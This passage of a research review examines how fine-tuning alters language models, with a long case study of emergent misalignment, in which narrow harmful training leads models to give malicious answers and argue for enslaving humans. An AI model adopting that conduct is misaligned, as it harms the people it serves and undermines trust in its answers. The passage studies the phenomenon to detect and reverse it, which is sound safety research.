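A much simpler comparison can reveal what a model's fine-tuning data were about. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had trained on narrow topics. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, unrelated to the topic, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

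δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

They then translated δ into the words it most resembled and used δ to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes in reply to unrelated prompts.

To measure how informative the results were, they asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from them. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic.

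| Information available to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Kassem and colleagues compared this method with Delta-Crosscoder, using the same grading scale. The two scored about equally on three of the four kinds of model, and the simpler method did better on the fourth, the cat preference. However, the simpler method had the advantage of an agent that could question the models.

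These traces could be part of how the model represents what it learned, or a by-product of training on a single topic. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that substituting the original's activations along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

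Mixing ordinary text into the training data also weakened the trace. One ordinary text for every ten narrow ones weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent no longer scored above 2 on average. In two of the models, the false facts survived this far better than the trace did. The trace can therefore mostly disappear while the learned content remains, which suggests that much of the trace is a by-product. In the Llama model, though, the mixture also weakened belief in the false facts, so the two cannot always be separated.

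A constant shift of this kind affects the output and may last, but by itself it is weak evidence of structural change, because moving every activation by the same amount doesn't require a new way of computing anything. The absence of a shift is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because broad training for chat left few traces or none.

The ten models used to test Delta-Crosscoder came from the same four kinds of narrow training, so some of its success may depend on a strong, uniform signal that ordinary fine-tuning would not produce.

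### New mechanisms or new uses for old ones

Several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that small networks in artificial settings usually learned a thin "wrapper" over their old capabilities. A few gradient steps on a related task brought back capabilities that seemed to have changed. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found that representations from an earlier checkpoint can reverse behaviour that fine-tuning introduced, although this does not show where in the network the change lies.

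In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of training using mechanisms the base model already had. They studied "thinking models", which are trained to reason at length before answering. They sorted the sentences of each model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of step.

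They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the corresponding vector steers the base model. The measure of success is

recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

Three of the thinking models came from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, which allows a close comparison on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems:

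| Thinking model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of another model's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of problems, recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for models trained by imitation, but their individual results average 11% only if QwQ is included. The four imitation models alone average about 8.5%. With either figure, recovery is much lower for imitation than for reinforcement learning.

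The hybrids based on reinforcement learning steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens, so the vectors had little opportunity to determine the answers. Controls on two of these pairs support this interpretation. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, compared with 20 to 28% when the categories were chosen at random. With random directions of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Timing also mattered, because steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger model and nothing in the smaller one.

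Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it could already perform. This is plausible, but the hybrid needs the thinking model to run alongside the base model, and its steering vectors were learned from the thinking model's tokens. As with the baking claim, part of what looks like an ability the base model already had may have come from the vectors.

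The imitation models are the main evidence for changed mechanisms. They perform as well as the others, but steering the base model reproduces little of their improvement, which suggests that training gave them new ways of reasoning or substantially altered old ones. Steering reproduced more of the improvement in the larger imitation models, perhaps because a larger base model can already perform more of the steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could also mean that their method failed to find the right vectors. The experiments mostly concern mathematics, so the contrast between the imitation models and the others might be different in other subjects.

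The evidence from tool use is more mixed. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders and passed each model's activations through them. The base model then named a correct tool in 6.8% of test cases on average, up from zero, but it never produced the required format. Some of the ability to choose a tool therefore seems to rest on features the two models share, while the format appears specific to the trained model.

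Steering one exclusive feature raised the trained model's rate of correct tool names by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82). A crosscoder without reserved sections needed 33 features to reach a similar improvement, so the number of features depends on how the dictionary divides up the activations, and the result doesn't show that training created a single feature. Passing the trained model's activations through a crosscoder also raised its score, from 19% to 50% on average, although an imperfect copy would be expected to lower it. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder filters out noise. Whatever the reason, the score is evidently sensitive to disturbances unrelated to any particular feature.

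Whether a change counts as a new mechanism or a new use for an old one also depends on the level of description. A model that has learned when to backtrack through reinforcement learning must contain something that determines when, which the training either built or greatly strengthened. A study of how the model chooses between reasoning steps might therefore find a reorganisation, even if the list of steps it can perform has changed little.

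## Combining the tests, with emergent misalignment as an example

Every test for structural change has its own typical errors. In the table below, a false positive is a report of structural change in a network that has only drifted, and a false negative is a structural change that the test misses.

| Test | What it detects | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline band | A difference larger than chance usually produces | Ordinary drift, if the control runs were too short | A shift that every rerun shares |
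| Persistence | Behaviour that survives new wordings, contexts and training | A lasting change of style | A trait that the test prompts don't bring out |
| Reversal | How much it takes to restore the old behaviour | General damage that blocks recovery | A new mechanism that retraining disables at one weak point |
| Local learning coefficient | A change in the complexity of the solution | A badly tuned sampler | A new mechanism of equal complexity |
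| Loss barrier | Higher loss between two solutions | A symmetry that nobody removed | Different mechanisms joined by a low-loss path |
| Ablation | Components that a behaviour depends on | An old component that has lost its backup | A component whose backup takes over |
| Transplantation and steering | Activations that produce the behaviour in one checkpoint only | An old direction that has moved to new coordinates | A vector that supplies the new content itself |
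| Model diffing | Features that training added, removed or altered | An old feature that a sparsity penalty makes look new | A change too small to earn a place in the dictionary |

Most of these weaknesses differ from one test to the next, so a second test can often catch a mistake in the first. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the results and on how often the tests fail together.

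### Strict and lenient rules

A researcher who requires every test to be positive will seldom mistake drift for structural change but will miss many real changes, especially partial ones, which may affect only one or two of the tests. Accepting any single positive result would miss very few changes but raise many false alarms.

Suppose each of three tests is positive for 10% of networks that have only drifted and 80% of networks that have changed structurally, and that the tests' errors are independent. All three are then positive for 0.1³ = 0.1% of drifted networks and 0.8³ = 51.2% of changed ones. At least one is positive for 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of drifted networks and 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of changed ones. The last column is for a population in which one network in ten has changed structurally.

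| Rule | Drifted networks reported as changed | Real changes detected | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 10% | 80% | 47% |
| All three positive | 0.1% | 51.2% | 98% |
| At least two positive | 2.8% | 89.6% | 78% |
| Any one positive | 27.1% | 99.2% | 29% |

In practice, tests often fail together. If two tests use the same language model to grade answers and that model scores long answers too highly, both tests will be wrong about the same networks. Suppose a common cause gives all three tests the same result in half of all cases, and the tests are independent in the other half. Each test is as accurate as before, but the correlation between any two is now 0.5.

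| Rule, with correlated tests | Drifted networks reported as changed | Real changes detected | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three positive | 5.1% | 65.6% | 59% |
| At least two positive | 6.4% | 84.8% | 60% |
| Any one positive | 18.6% | 89.6% | 35% |

A unanimous positive result is correct 98% of the time when the tests are independent, but 59% of the time when their correlation is 0.5, which is only modestly better than a single test.

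A researcher can also combine the results into a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. With independent tests, each positive result multiplies the odds of a real change by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, two positive results and one negative give odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a probability of 61%. Researchers rarely know their tests' error rates this precisely, and the multiplication overstates the evidence if the tests are correlated.

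The working definition requires a structural change to meet every condition, so the rule for combining conditions has to be strict. Evidence that a change is lasting, for example, can't make up for a failure to exceed ordinary variation. A majority rule is reasonable for several tests of the same condition, such as three kinds of intervention on one mechanism.

### Choosing tests that fail differently

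Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they can't settle a causal question with a randomised trial. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend combining approaches whose main sources of bias are largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same question, and researchers should state each one's likely biases and, where possible, their direction. Ideally, some of the biases point in opposite directions, because bias alone is then unlikely to make the results agree.

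Lawlor and colleagues don't count several statistical analyses of one dataset as triangulation, because the same unmeasured factors can distort them all. By this standard, ranking one sparse autoencoder's features in three ways on the same prompts counts as one approach. Ablation and transplantation complement each other better. Ablation tends to understate a component's importance when a backup component compensates, while a transplant can overstate it by carrying over changes from earlier layers. If both tests identify the same attention head, neither weakness easily explains the result.

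Psychologists have a way to check whether two measurements agree because they measure the same thing or because they use the same method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) point out that every test score reflects both a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as ratings by classmates. They recommend measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, which is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires, among other things, that these correlations be stronger than those between different traits, even traits measured by the same method.

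Many tests fail this comparison. In data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest, when much of the correlation probably came from measuring both traits by the same method.

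For a neural network, the traits are the properties that training may have changed, and the methods are the tests. Suppose a researcher grades a model's answers for malice and for sarcasm at many checkpoints, and also has an internal measure of malice. If the malice grades correlate more strongly with the sarcasm grades than with the internal measure, the grader may be unable to tell malice from sarcasm.

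Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the approach's original guidelines mix real relationships with measurement error and include no formal significance tests. The line between trait and method also depends on what is being studied. The length of a model's answers is a nuisance to someone studying malice but a trait of interest to someone studying style.

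Requiring several criteria can also add less than it seems to. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria to 360 comparisons of personality scores from language models. The comparisons passed the individual criteria 99%, 79% and 71% of the time, and 68% passed all three. If the criteria were independent, about 56% would have passed all three. The hardest criterion alone excluded 29% of the comparisons, and the other two excluded only about 3% more.

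### A procedure in eight steps

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly something to plan in advance, by choosing complementary approaches. The first two steps below should therefore be done before anyone sees the results.

1. **Name the level of description and the equivalence relation.** For example, the claim might concern which attention heads carry a piece of information, ignoring the order of the heads within a layer.
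2. **Fix the predictions and thresholds.** Write down which results would support drift, a re-weighted mechanism or a new one, and how large each effect has to be. Include at least one result that would count against the favoured explanation.
3. **Measure the baseline band.** Repeat the training with other seeds for the same number of steps, and repeat the readings on a single checkpoint. Add a control run on harmless data of the same kind.
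4. **Remove the symmetries.** Match the units or use a measure that ignores their order and scale, and treat the reruns in the same way. If some symmetries remain, a difference in weights is only a reason to look further.
5. **Test the behaviour.** Vary the wording, the context and the later training, and draw enough answers to estimate each rate. Record surface properties such as length and tone as well.
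6. **Intervene causally.** Apply at least two kinds of intervention with different weaknesses to both checkpoints, and compare each with random interventions of the same size.
7. **Attempt a reversal within a set budget.** State the data and the number of updates in advance. Include material the network has never seen, to separate recovery from new learning, and then try to bring the changed behaviour back.
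8. **Report a graded verdict.** State for each level whether the evidence supports drift, a change in behaviour alone, a re-weighted mechanism or a new mechanism, and how strongly. "Undetermined" is a legitimate grade.

The order matters most for the early steps. A researcher who chooses a threshold after seeing the curves can find a transition in almost any run, and a causal test is hard to interpret without knowing how much its results vary on an unchanged network. The competing explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* are another reason to use more than one causal criterion.

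### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans. Later researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, legal and financial advice.

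Emergent misalignment is a good example for combining the tests because brief training changes the model's behaviour a great deal, and further brief training seems to change it back. The fine-tuning may have altered the process that determines the model's responses, or it may have produced a shallow pattern of behaviour that depends on details of the data.

**The behaviour exceeds ordinary variation.** In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers in several subjects, with three seeds for each. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became similarly misaligned, so the effect can't be only a loss of that training.

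How widely the misalignment spreads depends on the kind of request. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). A model that had learned to give harmful tutoring misbehaved most on other tutoring requests, whatever the subject. Changing the task reduced the misbehaviour more than changing the subject did.

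### Evidence for an internal change

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder they had trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after harmful fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top 1,000. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call "toxic persona", responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

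This feature revealed a change that the behavioural test missed. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the feature's activity rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Misalignment appeared only when the harmful share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues also found evidence in the written reasoning of models they had rewarded for bad answers, which sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" or a similar character. This observation doesn't depend on the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's errors can't affect it.

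Many of the other features that controlled misalignment concern sarcasm, so the grader could have mislabeled sarcastic answers as malicious. Campbell and Fiske's method is meant to expose this kind of confusion. Wang and colleagues partly guarded against it by giving satirical or absurd answers a separate label and leaving them out of the misalignment score.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They compared each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one on the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel. Steering a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, while harmful fine-tuning produced them at most 35% of the time. In three of the models, they also steered with features picked at random from the 200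 whose activity had shifted most. These produced average misalignment rates of 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the features selected by meaning.

In their tests, the size of a feature's shift did not predict how strongly it could produce misalignment, and only a fifth of the candidate features produced any. Some features that readily caused misalignment did not suppress it in models already misaligned. So a feature that can cause misalignment is not always one that fine-tuning used.

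Other work has found directions and components shared by different misaligned models. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and a direction from one model could suppress misbehaviour in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They copied each head's output from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the misaligned direction. Of the 368 heads tested, three ranked in the top five on this measure for all three models.

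They then tested the heads' causal role by running each misaligned model with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by the original model's. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Harmful training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
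| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, and the three shared heads were partly interchangeable between models. Three random lists of five heads would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. But the models started from the same weights and had nearly the same training recipe, and Haseeb and Tahir estimated every direction from answers written by the medical model. Some overlap was therefore likely even if the models had learned rather different things. The replacement test also used only nine prompts.

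### New mechanism or new strength?

Most of this evidence suggests that fine-tuning strengthened something the model already had. GPT-4o's autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, so harmful fine-tuning could not have created the toxic persona feature. This answers the objection that the steering vector may have supplied the new content. But the autoencoder's dictionary was made before fine-tuning, so it has no entries for features that fine-tuning created. Using it almost inevitably biases the analysis toward finding a re-weighted mechanism rather than a new one.

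Removing weights is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified a small set of weights that contributed to emergent misalignment and set them to zero before fine-tuning. The model could still learn the narrow harmful task, but it misbehaved less elsewhere. In most cases, removing weights identified with one subject also reduced misalignment from training on another. The broad misbehaviour therefore depends partly on weights that were useful to it before the harmful training began. Orgad and colleagues caution that these weights are necessary but not the whole mechanism.

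A steering experiment on Llama-3.3-70B also suggests that old representations survive. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model reduced it to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. This result rules out a complete change of coordinates but not a moderate one, so the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction is too strong. Even if the direction had turned by 45 degrees, the old vector would still have about 71% of its length along the new one.

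There is also evidence that the known features are not the only route to misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) held a chosen set of features in place during harmful fine-tuning. This prevented emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with continued training. It may have come back through other existing features or through new ones, and its return alone doesn't show which.

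### How easily the behaviour reverses

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5% in as many steps. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so unrelated data may suppress the broad behaviour while leaving more of the narrow one.

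Askin and colleagues tried every combination of 12 harmful datasets and 12 harmless ones on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training on most of the harmless datasets brought misalignment close to zero, even when both the subject and the task differed from those of the harmful data. Each dataset had 4,100 training prompts, so the results are evidence that misalignment can be reversed, but little evidence of how quickly.

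Corrective data does not always work. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one corrective task reduced misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B after two kinds of harmful training but had no effect after training on bad medical advice. The medical advice had improved the model's performance on the corrective task, whereas the other two datasets had worsened it. The study suggests that reversal works by restoring a damaged ability. This explanation fits all three cases, but three is a small number to base a rule on.

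A model that behaves well again may still differ from the original. Huang and colleagues found faster relearning, which they call rehearsal priming. They also measured the probability that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first-stage training text after the model's misalignment score had returned to its starting level. When the harmful stage had lasted 1,024 steps, the average log probability per token was still 0.18 to 0.19 nats above the original model's in all three seeds, so each token was on average about 1.2 times as probable.

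Some of that difference could have come from the harmless second stage, which also taught the model to write advice, since the original model had apparently not had this training. In the other experiments, a longer first stage left a larger difference, which is evidence that the first stage left a lasting trace. For misalignment the pattern was noisy, and in one seed a first stage of 512 steps left a much larger difference than one of 1,024. Huang and colleagues advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone, and the relearning results support that advice better than these probabilities do.

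### Rao and colleagues' training loops

If reversal is as easy as these studies suggest, a model might be switched back and forth many times. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026). They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One training sequence used risky, safe, then risky answers (bad–good–bad), and the other used the opposite order (good–bad–good). They ran the experiments with rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA adapters.

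To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. With 400 answers, a misalignment rate of 20% has a sampling margin of about 4 percentage points either way, not counting variation between questions and training runs.

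In the initial results, misalignment rose sharply during the first harmful phase, dropped within 40 safe examples, and stayed low even when harmful training resumed. From these results alone, someone could have concluded that a small amount of good data makes a model resistant to bad data.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, repeating the harmful training made the realigned model misaligned again, so its apparent protection had depended on answer length. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice. In their abstract, they also say that the rapid realignment itself largely disappeared, but in the caption to the length-matched results they still describe a trend of realignment, so the loss of protection is the clearer finding.

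They don't establish why length mattered. A long answer contains more tokens to learn from, so 40 long answers may simply amount to more training than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to write at length, which could have affected the grading. Vetter and colleagues have separate evidence that the form of the data matters. Human-written web documents that strongly activated the misalignment features did not reliably misalign a model, while synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did.

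### A rotation that did not track behaviour

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden internal transition. Turner and colleagues (2025) had reported a sharp one in a rank-1 adapter, along with the onset of misalignment. The measure compares the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

r = cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

The value of r is −1 when the weights move in a straight line, +1 when they reverse direction, and near 0 when their steps are in unrelated random directions. A spike in r therefore marks a sharp turn in the path of the weights.

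Rao and colleagues found a spike at about step 200 of the first harmful phase, but it did not coincide with a change in misalignment. The later phases had many peaks and troughs, and the oscillations grew from one phase to the next whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient sizes weren't a reliable signal either.

This is good evidence against using the rotation as a general warning sign. But the comparison, as described, is flawed because it pairs the spike in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 adapter. That may be a mistake in the text, since Rao and colleagues report the same lack of correspondence in every set-up.

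The measure also does not correct for rotation symmetry. In a rank-32 adapter, the two matrices can rotate in opposite directions so that the rotations cancel in their product. Measuring each matrix separately would then show a turn even though the network's function had not changed. A rank-1 adapter has much less of this freedom, since its two vectors can only exchange scale and sign. Measuring the rotation of the product would avoid the problem for both kinds of adapter.

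### The verdict on emergent misalignment

| Test | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|
| Comparison with harmless training | The change in behaviour exceeds ordinary variation |
| New contexts | The change is broad, but its strength depends on the task |
| Further training | The behaviour does not last through most harmless fine-tuning |
| Reversal | Behaviour is reversible; its speed, and any protection afterwards, depend on the data |
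| Relearning | Some trace of the harmful training probably remains |
| Steering, head replacement and weight removal | Fine-tuning mainly re-weighted mechanisms the model already had |
| Adapter rotation | Undetermined |
| Loss landscape | Undetermined, because these studies did not measure the LLC or loss barriers |

There is strong evidence of a real internal change at the level of features and attention heads. It comes from several kinds of intervention, in models from several families, with random controls. Its main weakness is that most of the studies use language models as graders and many share the same small question sets, so their errors are probably correlated. There is only weak evidence that fine-tuning built a new mechanism, partly because the most common tools are poorly suited to finding one.

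Whether the change is structural then depends on what it has to survive. If "lasting" includes surviving training on a few thousand harmless examples, emergent misalignment usually doesn't meet the definition. The remaining trace might meet it, but only as a lasting change in how readily the model learns, not in how it answers.

Rao and colleagues' results weaken claims about fast, protective realignment and about a sudden turn in the weights. They don't contradict the steering experiments, because the study did not track persona features or intervene on attention heads. The study also covers only one model and mainly one financial dataset. A more decisive experiment would repeat the training loops with matched answer lengths and several seeds, and track the persona features and shared heads through every phase. If those components returned to their original strengths each time the original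 behaviour returned, the change would be a reversible re-weighting. If the behaviour returned while they stayed altered, or while other components took over, the model would have reached it by a new route.
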